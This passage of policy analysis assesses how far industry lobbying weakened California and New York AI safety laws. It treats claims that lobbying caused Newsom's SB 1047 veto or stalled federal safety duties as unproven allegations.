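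Industry lobbying probably made the enacted laws less strict overall. Most of the late changes reduced developers' duties, and the need to fix drafting faults explains only some of them. But Newsom and Hochul both wanted milder laws than the strict bills they received, so lobbying may better explain why the laws lack audits and early warnings than why they rely on disclosure rather than a release ban.

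The claim that lobbying caused Newsom's veto of SB 1047 remains an allegation, because he had enough reasons of his own and no public document shows what changed his mind, if anything did. The claim that companies have kept Congress from imposing safety duties is also an allegation. They had the motive and the access, but most attempts to change federal policy fail even when nobody opposes them.
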